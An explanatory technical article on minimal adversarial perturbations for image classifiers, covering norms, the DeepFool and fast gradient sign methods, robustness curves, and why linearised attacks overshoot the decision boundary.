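# Minimal adversarial perturbations: how attacks find them, why they overshoot, and how to shrink and compare them

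## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a different answer. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest such change for a given input, and its size is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the answer switches. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) framed finding it as an optimisation problem and named the altered images adversarial examples. Researchers now use these distances to measure a model's robustness and to study the shape of the regions into which a network divides its inputs.

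### Scores, margins and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class it can recognise. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, which by convention run from 0 to 1; a colour image needs three values per pixel. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose constants (the parameters) come from training. Networks usually convert the raw scores, or logits, into probabilities, but this keeps the scores in the same order and so never changes the label.

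The margin function is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than y

Here x is the input, y its original class and f_j(x) the score of class j. If a photograph scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.0 for "dog" and 0.5 for "horse", its margin is 4.1 − 3.0 = 1.1. The margin stays positive while the input keeps its label and reaches zero where the top two classes tie. The set of all these tied inputs is the decision boundary.

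The gradient of the margin function, written ∇m(x), lists the rate at which the margin changes when each pixel value alone changes slightly. For a small change δ to the whole image, m(x + δ) is close to m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Computing the scores takes a forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network. Computing the gradient also takes a backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the scores back to the pixels. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the parameters, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input.

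Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming white-box access, since nobody can count on keeping a defence secret. The paper also argues that random testing is a poor substitute for a deliberate search, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs one time in a billion.

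### Norms and dual norms

Which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm, a rule that assigns each perturbation a single size. Four norms are in common use, and they give the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) four different sizes.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | Dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries that change | 2 | none |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | ℓ∞ |
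| ℓ2 | straight-line (Euclidean) length | 0.5 | ℓ2 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | ℓ1 |

For p ≥ 1, the formula is ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), and ℓ∞ is its limit as p goes to infinity. The ℓ0 count is called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged. On colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count altered pixels rather than altered colour values, so readers need to check what each paper counts before comparing ℓ0 figures.

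Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by a faint 8/255 gives a change of 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 1.74 in ℓ2, whereas switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a change of 1 in both. The faint shift is therefore much smaller than the single switch under ℓ∞ but larger under ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner consider no norm a perfect measure of how similar images look to people.

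The dual norm sets a limit on how much a perturbation of a given size can move the margin. For an ℓp norm with p of 1 or more, the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality states that |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p for any two vectors w and δ, and for every w some δ attains equality. Take a linear classifier with two pixels, whose margin is m(x) = w·x + b with w = (3, 4), and an input with margin 2. Reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −2, so the perturbation must have a size of at least 2/‖w‖_q:

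- in ℓ2, 2/5 = 0.4, which δ = (−0.24, −0.32) attains
- in ℓ∞, 2/7 ≈ 0.29, which an equal decrease in both pixels attains
- in ℓ1, 2/4 = 0.5, which δ = (0, −0.5) attains by spending everything on the steeper pixel.

Chan (2020) derives the ℓ∞ case from Hölder's inequality in *Min-Distance Attacks*. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) derives the general formula, |w·x + b|/‖w‖_q, with Lagrange multipliers.

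### The minimum-norm problem and the fixed-budget problem

For an image with d values, the minimum-norm problem reads:

minimise ‖δ‖_p
subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The condition on m requires the label to change. The other constraint keeps every pixel within its legal range, so a pixel at full brightness can only get darker. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) counts a tie as success, as the formula here does, while *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) requires a strictly negative margin. In practice, the two definitions differ only by an arbitrarily small extra step. Robustness tests take y to be the correct label, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong has a distance of zero.

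For a linear classifier with no pixel-range constraint, the dual-norm formula gives the exact solution. A neural network's margin function is not convex, so the problem can have several separate local solutions. Croce and Hein describe the problem as NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier. Exact methods exist, but they do not scale to large networks. Minimum-norm attacks are heuristics that look for a small perturbation, with no guarantee of finding the smallest.

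In a fixed-budget attack, the tester chooses a budget ε and the attack looks for the worst outcome within it, for example by minimizing m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and the pixel range. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) presents the fixed-budget and minimal-perturbation problems as two ways of resolving the same trade-off, since a more confident misclassification usually requires a larger perturbation. The fixed-budget objective doesn't reward staying close to the original image, so a successful attack shows that the label can change within ε but is a poor guide to the smallest perturbation that would change it.

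Both problems also come in targeted form. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, as in the original formulation by Szegedy and colleagues. The minimal untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the minimal targeted ones, so one can find it by running a targeted attack for every wrong class, though this takes more computation. Carlini and Wagner do this for data with ten classes, but on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they try only 100 randomly sampled targets per image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses a target only to steer the search and accepts any misclassification that results.

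### Two conditions on the shortest perturbation

In the ℓ2 norm, the minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to the boundary there. Both facts have short proofs if the boundary is smooth near the end point and no pixel is at a limit of its range. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) bases an attack on this geometry.

Suppose a perturbation δ ends beyond the boundary, where the margin is negative. The margin is positive at x and changes continuously along the line from x to x + δ, so it is zero at some point x + tδ with 0 < t < 1. The perturbation tδ reaches the boundary and is shorter than δ, so δ is not minimal. This argument also holds in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and it holds when pixels are limited to their allowed range, because a straight line between two legal images contains only legal images.

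Now suppose that δ ends on the boundary but meets it at a slant. Then some direction u along the boundary leads partly back towards x, which means that u·δ is negative. A slide of length s in that direction changes the squared length of the perturbation to

‖δ + su‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2s(u·δ) + s²‖u‖²

For small s, the negative middle term outweighs the last one. The boundary may curve away from the direction u, but correcting for this adds only another term of order s². The slide therefore gives a shorter perturbation that still ends on the boundary, so a minimal δ must be perpendicular to the boundary. The margin is constant along the boundary, so its gradient is also perpendicular to the boundary, and the condition becomes δ = −λ∇m(x + δ) for some positive number λ. In practice, one can test this condition by computing the cosine of the angle between −δ and the gradient at the end point, which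 should be 1.

A minimal perturbation is not always perpendicular to the boundary. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and Croce and Hein point out that such networks are linear in patches. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at creases, where there is no single perpendicular direction. The right-angle rule also applies only to ℓ2. In the two-pixel example, the ℓ1-minimal perturbation (0, −0.5) is not parallel to the gradient (3, 4). In general, the perturbation and the gradient must satisfy Hölder's inequality with equality.

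Even where the provisos hold, a perturbation can satisfy both conditions and still not be the shortest. For example, suppose a classifier with two inputs has a "cat" region shaped like an ellipse, 10 units wide and 2 units tall, and an image lies 0.2 units above its centre. The boundary is 0.8 units away straight up, which is the true minimum, and 1.2 units away straight down. The downward perturbation also meets the boundary at a right angle, and moving its endpoint slightly along the boundary makes it longer. It is therefore a local minimum, 50% longer than necessary, and an attack that tests only small adjustments cannot leave it.

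If the image is at the exact centre of the ellipse, a perturbation sideways to one of the pointed ends, 5 units away, also meets both conditions. But moving its endpoint along the boundary in either direction shortens it, so it is not even a local minimum. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that, where the boundary bends around the input, the radius of curvature at a nearest point must be larger than the point's distance from the input. The radius at the pointed end is only 0.2, while at the top and bottom of the ellipse, 1 unit from the centre, it is 25.

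In real networks, an image has many adversarial perturbations of nearly minimal length. Paiton and colleagues searched around 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, they looked for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. They did not count local minima, but the result suggests that finding a short perturbation is much easier than finding the shortest.

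### Why a weak attack flatters the model

Any misclassified image within the pixel range is at least as far from x as the minimal one, so every successful attack gives an upper bound on the true distance. Averaging over many images does not cancel the errors, because they are all overestimates. A weak attack returns long perturbations or none, and both make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that the attacks of their day sometimes drastically overestimated the minimal size. Lower bounds require a proof about the network, which is much harder to obtain.

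Defensive distillation shows how large such an error can be. The method trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one. It had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image. Distillation had stopped particular attacks from finding adversarial examples but had not removed the examples. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues later observed that other researchers had quickly shown that the evaluations of most proposed defences were incorrect or incomplete.

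The same bias can distort comparisons within a single model. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) uses attack distances to check whether a classifier is less robust for some groups than for others. For each group, it computes the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose attack distance exceeds a threshold. If the attack works better on one group's images, part of the measured gap comes from the attack.

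### The robustness curve

A single average hides how the distances spread across images. The robustness curve keeps that information: it plots, for every budget ε, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may use perturbations up to that size. With d(x) for the distance found for input x, Scionis and colleagues write it as

ρ(ε) = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

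Suppose an attack on five images returns the distances 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, where the zero is for an image that the classifier already gets wrong. The curve starts at 80%, the model's ordinary accuracy, and drops to 60% at a budget of 0.3, 40% at 0.4, 20% at 0.9 and zero at 1.5. One run of a minimum-norm attack finds all five distances, and sorting them gives the whole curve, while a fixed-budget attack gives only one point per run. Because the distances are upper bounds, the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

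Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing figures at a single budget with such curves, and later benchmarks condense them into scores. A single budget is not enough to compare two models because their curves can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks. At a budget of 1/255, a network trained on attacked images kept 62% accuracy and one trained with a special robust loss function kept 57%, but at 4/255 the second was ahead, 43% to 32%, and at 8/255 it led 27% to 8%. Risse and colleagues also examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported results at only one budget.

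## The linearised step: how DeepFool measures the distance to a boundary

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the minimal perturbation exactly. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula to attack neural networks. The algorithm replaces the network with a linear classifier that matches it near the current image, moves the image to the linear classifier's boundary, and repeats these steps until the network's label changes. The length of the resulting perturbation estimates the original image's distance to the network's decision boundary.

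### The shortest path to a plane

A classifier with two classes needs only one score, f(x), whose sign gives the label. For an input on the positive side, f is the margin function. If f(x) = w·x + b, the decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to the vector w.

A perturbation r reaches the plane when f(x) + w·r = 0. Any r is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part adds length but contributes nothing to w·r, so the shortest r leaves it out and equals tw for some number t. Substituting this gives f(x) + t‖w‖² = 0, and therefore

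r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

The length of r is |f(x)|/‖w‖, in agreement with the dual-norm formula for ℓ2.

### Repeating the step on a curved boundary

A network's score is not linear, but close to any point x_i it nearly equals its linearisation, f(x_i) + ∇f(x_i)·r. The graph of the linearisation is the tangent plane to the graph of f at x_i, and the points where the linearisation is zero form a flat substitute for the true boundary. DeepFool applies the point-to-plane formula with the gradient in place of w:

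x_{i+1} = x_i − f(x_i) ∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖²

If x_{i+1} still has the original label, the algorithm computes a new gradient there and takes another step. It returns the sum of all the steps as the perturbation.

Consider a classifier with two inputs and the score f(x1, x2) = 4 − x1² − 4x2². The score is positive inside an ellipse 4 units wide and 2 units tall. At the starting point (1, 0.5), f is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The gradient is (−2x1, −8x2) = (−2, −4), and its squared length is 20. The first step is −2(−2, −4)/20 = (0.2, 0.4), which has length 0.447 and leads to (1.2, 0.9). The linearisation is zero there, but the true score is 4 − 1.44 − 3.24 = −0.68. The label has changed, so the algorithm stops after one step.

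When the input is a single number, the update becomes x − f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding a root of f. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, but f(x) = 0 is only one equation, so its linearised form has many solutions, and DeepFool takes the one closest to x_i. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that numerical analysts already knew this scheme as the normal flow method. Walker and Watson had studied it as a way to trace implicitly defined curves in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems* (1990). Each step is normal (perpendicular) to the surface on which f keeps its current value. One can also read the update as gradient descent with a step size recomputed at every iteration.

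### Choosing among many classes

With more than two classes, each rival class k has its own boundary with the original class y, where f_k = f_y. DeepFool linearises all of these boundaries at x_i and estimates the distance to each as

(f_y(x_i) − f_k(x_i)) / ‖∇f_k(x_i) − ∇f_y(x_i)‖

DeepFool steps to the nearest linearised boundary, recomputing which one is nearest at every iteration. For a linear classifier, the region with label y is a polyhedron, and this rule finds its nearest face exactly.

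The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. The photograph in the earlier example scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.0 for "dog" and 0.5 for "horse", so the gaps are 1.1 and 3.6. If the gradient difference has length 0.5 for "dog" and 3 for "horse", the estimated distances are 2.2 and 1.2, and DeepFool steps towards "horse".

This rule requires a gradient for every class, or about a thousand backward passes per iteration on ImageNet. To save time, *deepfool.py* (a PyTorch implementation) and CleverHans (a collection of attacks) by default consider only the ten classes with the highest scores at the start. They can therefore miss a nearer boundary with a lower-ranked class.

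Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) use an idea similar to DeepFool's linearised distance in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. They choose target classes by assuming that the network is almost linear near the input, whereas earlier attacks used the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their attack matched the successes of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and fooled the classifier on additional images, while running five times as fast.

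### Other norms and the fast gradient sign method

To measure perturbations in another norm, DeepFool replaces the Euclidean length of the gradient with its dual norm, both when it chooses a class and when it computes the step. For two classes and p between 1 and infinity, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and g = ∇f(x_i), the change to pixel j is

r_j = −f(x_i) |g_j|^(q−1) sign(g_j) / ‖g‖_q^q

The size of this step in the ℓp norm is |f(x_i)|/‖g‖_q. For the ℓ∞ norm, the step is −f(x_i) sign(g)/‖g‖₁, which changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the score. At p = 1, q is infinite and the general formula for the step no longer works. *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method* (Polyak and Tremba, 2017) gives a solution for that case, which changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient. If a few such steps are enough, most pixels stay unchanged. In the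 ellipse example, one step crosses the boundary under each of the three norms.

| Norm | First step from (1, 0.5) | Size in that norm | f at the new point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.447 | −0.68 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.333 | −0.56 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1 |

The ℓ0 count has no dual norm, so it has no such formula. SparseFool, an attack that tries to alter only a few pixels, uses DeepFool as a component. In the library adversarial-attacks-pytorch, SparseFool has a separate parameter, 3 by default, for scaling DeepFool's perturbation.

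The ℓ∞ step is closely related to the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had proposed a year earlier. They started from a linear score with n inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude of a, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εan. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation remains ε however large n is. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the score moves by 3.9. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same trick to work on them, and proposed the adversarial input

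x + ε sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J is the training loss, which grows as the network's scores fit the label y less well. The method takes one forward and one backward pass. For logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, it finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget.

In a two-class problem, the fast gradient sign method and the first ℓ∞ step of DeepFool point in the same direction but differ in length. The fast gradient sign method is a fixed-budget attack, so the tester chooses the length ε, whereas DeepFool computes a length for each image from its margin and gradient. Using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a more complex network.

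### When to stop, and why the result is stretched by 2%

DeepFool stops at the first point where the label differs from the original. Depending on how the score curves, the iteration may approach the boundary without ever crossing it. For example, if it starts outside the same ellipse at (4, 0), where f is negative, the steps lead to x1 = 2.5, then 2.05, then 2.0006, approaching the boundary at x1 = 2. In exact arithmetic every point stays outside, so the label never changes.

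Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. In this example the perturbation approaches a length of 2, and stretching it by 2% to 2.04 puts the end point at x1 = 1.96, inside the ellipse. They also lengthen perturbations that have already crossed the boundary, so the one that started at (1, 0.5) grows from 0.447 to 0.456.

The original algorithm does not make clear how the loop ends when no step crosses the boundary. *deepfool.py* applies the factor inside the loop, checking the label and computing the next gradient at the original image plus 1.02 times the accumulated steps. It stops after 50 iterations. The program calls η "overshoot", although DeepFool can end much further past the boundary than η alone would explain. The program also adds 0.0001 to the length of every step. *Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025)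 reports a constant of the same size in the official code and warns that it may make some steps too long.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues also varied the step length. On small ImageNet pictures and the common 50-layer network ResNet-50, the original algorithm needed 1.87 iterations on average. Dividing each step by 1.3 raised this to 2.22 but made the average perturbation 13% shorter. Adding momentum, so that each step also includes 0.3 times the previous one, lowered the average to 1.76 iterations but made the perturbations 13% longer. The full linearised step evidently often moves the image further than necessary.

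### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, two each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They divided the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image and averaged this ratio over the test images. They compared DeepFool with two other attacks. The first was the fast gradient sign method, with ε set to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images. The second was the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a target class, repeating the minimisation for a series of weights. The table gives the average relative size and the time per image, measured on a graphics card for ImageNet and on a 2015 laptop for the other datasets.

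| Network and data | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
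| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

DeepFool's perturbations were slightly shorter than those of the penalised method and took less than a thirtieth of the time to compute. DeepFool was 4 to 10 times slower than the fast gradient sign method, but its perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times shorter.

The second comparison favours DeepFool in two ways. The fast gradient sign method is designed for the ℓ∞ norm, not for ℓ2. It also applied a single ε to every image, large enough to fool the network on all but the most resistant tenth, whereas DeepFool's average includes many easy images that needed only short perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the test in the ℓ∞ norm on the four smaller networks, the advantage shrank to a factor of two to three.

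The DeepFool paper also examined the effect of training on perturbations that are too long. Five extra rounds of training on DeepFool's adversarial images made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust and one CIFAR-10 network about 40% more robust, as measured by DeepFool. Training on images from the fast gradient sign method sometimes made networks less robust, and it raised the test error of the MNIST LeNet from 1% to 4.4%. To check whether length was the cause, the paper doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training, and robustness also fell. A possible reason is that a large enough perturbation turns one digit into another, so the network learns from wrong labels.

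Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) later used DeepFool in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* to measure how the distance between images and the decision boundary changed during training. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. They treat the lengths of the resulting perturbations as upper bounds on the true distances. All the measurements come from DeepFool, so a change in its error during training would also affect the trend.

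### What the convergence results promise

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their algorithm as greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the optimal perturbation, though they believed its perturbations were good approximations of the minimal ones. Results from newer attacks show that DeepFool's perturbations can be much longer than the minimal ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median length of 0.26 for DeepFool and 0.09 for SuperDeepFool.

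Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove that DeepFool's iteration converges under certain conditions. Their proposition concerns a two-class score f with a continuous gradient, and a ball of radius ε around the original image that contains at least one boundary point. It makes three assumptions:

- the gradient changes by at most β times the distance between any two points
- the gradient's length is at least ζ everywhere in the ball
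- the radius is small enough, with ε < (ζ/β)².

The iteration then converges to a point on the decision boundary. The proof bounds the error of the linearisation. After a step of length s, the remaining score is at most βs²/2, because the linearised score at the new point is zero. Dividing this by ζ, the smallest possible gradient norm, shows that the next step is no longer than βs²/(2ζ). Each step is therefore at most proportional to the square of the one before, so once the steps are short, they shrink very quickly.

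The third assumption is doubtful as printed. It compares a length with a squared length, so whether it holds depends on the units for pixel values, and the proof relies on a different inequality. Polyak and Tremba give a cleaner condition for the same iteration, β|f(x_0)|/(2ζ²) < 1 in this notation, provided that the ball is large enough to contain all the steps. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the ellipse example that starts at (4, 0) fails it for every choice of ball and still converges within a few steps.

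The proposition does not cover most practical uses of DeepFool. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and their gradients jump from one linear region to the next, which violates the first assumption. The algorithm also rarely runs long enough to converge. *Revisiting DeepFool* (Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), the first version of the SuperDeepFool paper, notes that DeepFool typically finds an adversarial example in fewer than four iterations and stops there, at a point that may not be on the boundary.

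Even when the iteration converges, the proposition guarantees only that it reaches a boundary point, which may not be the nearest one. Walker and Watson's 1990 theorem has the same limitation. The zeros of such an equation form a continuous surface, and the theorem guarantees convergence to a zero but does not specify which one. Polyak and Tremba also cannot guarantee that their solution is the closest to the starting point, and they list an algorithm that finds the closest one as a task for future research.

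Each DeepFool step is the shortest path from the current point x_i to the linearised boundary, but after the first step the update formula no longer includes the original image x_0. The steps can therefore add up to a perturbation that is not perpendicular to the boundary. Later attacks correct for this by including x_0 in the calculation.

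## Why linearised attacks overshoot, and what the excess length consists of

A perturbation can be too long because it runs past the decision boundary, or because it heads for a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. To tell these apart, follow the straight line from the original image x along the perturbation r, and let t be the fraction of r at which the line first reaches the boundary. If d* is the length of the minimal perturbation, the length of r splits into three parts:

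‖r‖ = d* + (t‖r‖ − d*) + (1 − t)‖r‖

The middle term is the direction error, the excess length that remains after r is shortened until it just reaches the boundary. The last term is the overshoot, the length of r beyond the boundary. Neither can be negative.

In the ellipse example, DeepFool's step from (1, 0.5) was 0.447 long but crossed the boundary after 0.353. The nearest boundary point, at about (1.11, 0.83), is 0.350 away. The overshoot is therefore about 0.095, or 21% of the step, and the error in direction adds only 0.003.

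Overshoot is easy to measure, since a line search finds t with a few forward passes. Direction error depends on d*, which is unknown for a large network. Replacing d* with the length of the shortest perturbation that any attack has found gives a lower bound on the direction error.

### Overshoot from curvature

DeepFool's step ends where the tangent to the margin function reaches zero, so it misses the boundary whenever the margin function curves. Let m be the margin at x, g the rate at which it falls at the start of the step, and κ the curvature along the step, which is positive if the fall speeds up. After a distance s, the margin is approximately

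m − gs − κs²/2

The tangent leaves out the last term and predicts a crossing at s = m/g. Measuring distance in multiples t of this predicted step turns the expression into

m(1 − t − at²/2), with a = mκ/g²

This is zero at t = (−1 + √(1 + 2a))/a. In the ellipse example, m is 2, κ is 6.8 and g² is 20, so a = 0.68 and the crossing lies at 0.789 of the predicted step. For small a, t is close to 1 − a/2.

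| a | True crossing, in predicted steps | Margin after the full step, as a share of m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | −100% |
| 0.68 | 0.789 | −34% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.225 | 15% |
| −0.5 | 2 | 25% |

The step goes too far when a is positive, because the margin falls faster than its tangent, and stops short when a is negative, so the attack needs another step. When a is below −0.5, the parabola turns upwards before it reaches zero, so this approximation has no crossing along the line. Because a is proportional to the margin, an attack that crosses on a later step, with little margin left, tends to overshoot less than one that crosses on its first step.

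The expansion needs care with ReLU networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, point out that the scores of such a network have zero curvature at almost every point, because the network is piecewise linear. They therefore measure how much the gradient changes over a finite distance. For an overshooting step, an even simpler method is to run one forward pass at the end point. This gives an effective value, a = −2m(x + r)/m(x), which describes the parabola through both measured margins.

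The same paper derives a lower bound of this form on the minimal perturbation, with the training loss in place of the margin and κ as the greatest curvature in any direction. If the loss is quadratic near the image, no perturbation shorter than the resulting fraction of the linearised distance can change the label. The bound therefore limits the whole excess of a single linearised step, including the part due to its direction error.

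Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that the gradient tends to point in strongly curved directions. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the loss gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. A linearised step therefore meets much more curvature than a random step. The 0.43 figure doesn't apply exactly to the margin, because the usual training loss is curved even when the margin is linear.

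Their comparison of attacks fits this explanation. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 11.0% accuracy against DeepFool but only 0.2% against projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack that took 20 gradient steps. For about one image in nine, DeepFool returned a perturbation that exceeded the budget, or none at all, even though one within the budget existed. After further training on adversarial examples, which made the loss much flatter, accuracy was nearly the same against both attacks, at 57.5% for DeepFool and 56.9% for projected gradient descent. The test doesn't separate overshoot from direction error, since curvature causes both.

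Because a equals the predicted distance m/g multiplied by the normalised curvature κ/g, a flatter network may not have a smaller a if its predicted distance is larger. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an average normalised curvature of 74 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and 4.3 and 1.7 for two networks trained on adversarial examples. But the boundary of an adversarially trained network is often around ten times as far away, which offsets much of the effect of its lower curvature.

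### Stopping early and stretching on purpose

DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. If it continued, curvature would do little harm, because the margin is negative on the far side and the same update would move the point back towards the boundary. In the ellipse example, one more step would lead from (1.2, 0.9) to about (1.172, 0.815), which is still misclassified but only 0.359 from the original image instead of 0.447. This would remove nine tenths of the excess. Croce and Hein list the early stop among the differences from their own attack and describe DeepFool's aim as quickly providing a perturbation of average quality.

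The deliberate factor of 1 + η adds a further 2%. If the steps had converged exactly to the boundary, the lengthened perturbation would cross it at 1/1.02, or 98%, of its length. Any overshoot much greater than 2% must therefore come from the steps. A larger factor is harmless if the attack later removes the surplus. Croce and Hein lengthen their steps by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 30% on a reduced version of ImageNet, then move each successful image back towards the original.

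Attacks that keep running after their first success visit many misclassified points, and the last is not always the closest to the original. Cinà and colleagues report that many implementations return the last one anyway, so their benchmark records every point that an attack submits to the model and keeps the closest misclassified one. A newer attack by Scionis and colleagues uses the linearised distance only to choose a starting budget, then stores the shortest successful perturbation it finds while adjusting that budget.

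Returning the last point instead of the best one can add overshoot, direction error or both. It cannot explain DeepFool's excess length, because DeepFool stops at the first adversarial point it finds and so has only one to return. Cinà and colleagues kept the best point for every attack in their benchmark, and still found two implementations of DeepFool among the worst ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

### How a perturbation comes to point the wrong way

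On a flat boundary, the direction error follows from a single angle. Suppose the shortened perturbation tr ends on the boundary and makes an angle θ with the boundary's normal. Only the part of tr along the normal brings the image closer to the boundary, so the distance actually needed is

d* = t‖r‖ cos θ

The shortened perturbation is 1% longer than necessary if the cosine is 0.99, and twice as long as necessary if it is 0.5. In the ellipse example, the cosine at the crossing is 0.9925 and the formula gives 0.3500, while the true distance is 0.3496. The formula slightly overestimates the distance because the boundary curves around the image, so the tangent line lies just outside the ellipse. If the boundary bulges towards the image instead, the formula can underestimate the true distance.

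One source of direction error is the first step. DeepFool moves along the gradient at x, but the shortest route follows the normal at the nearest boundary point, and the gradient can change direction between the two points. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a theorem that these two directions differ by less than any chosen angle if x is close enough to the boundary. The theorem doesn't give a number for "close enough", so we can't use it to check whether a given photograph is.

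Later steps can make the direction worse because they don't take the original image into account. Suppose DeepFool takes a step of 0.3, then turns by a right angle and reaches a flat boundary with a step of 0.4 perpendicular to it. The perturbation has a length of 0.5, but the boundary was only 0.4 from the original image, because the first step ran parallel to the boundary and got no closer to it. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal is 0.8, and 0.5 × 0.8 gives the correct distance.

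Croce and Hein identify the lack of a pull towards the original image as DeepFool's main problem, and their ablation study supports them. Adding such a pull made the attack stronger than DeepFool on an adversarially trained MNIST network in the ℓ∞ norm. It also helped in versions that moved back towards the original after every success, so it did more than remove overshoot. This result covers only one network and one norm. On ordinary networks, DeepFool often needs only one or two steps, so errors have few steps over which to accumulate and the first gradient may matter more.

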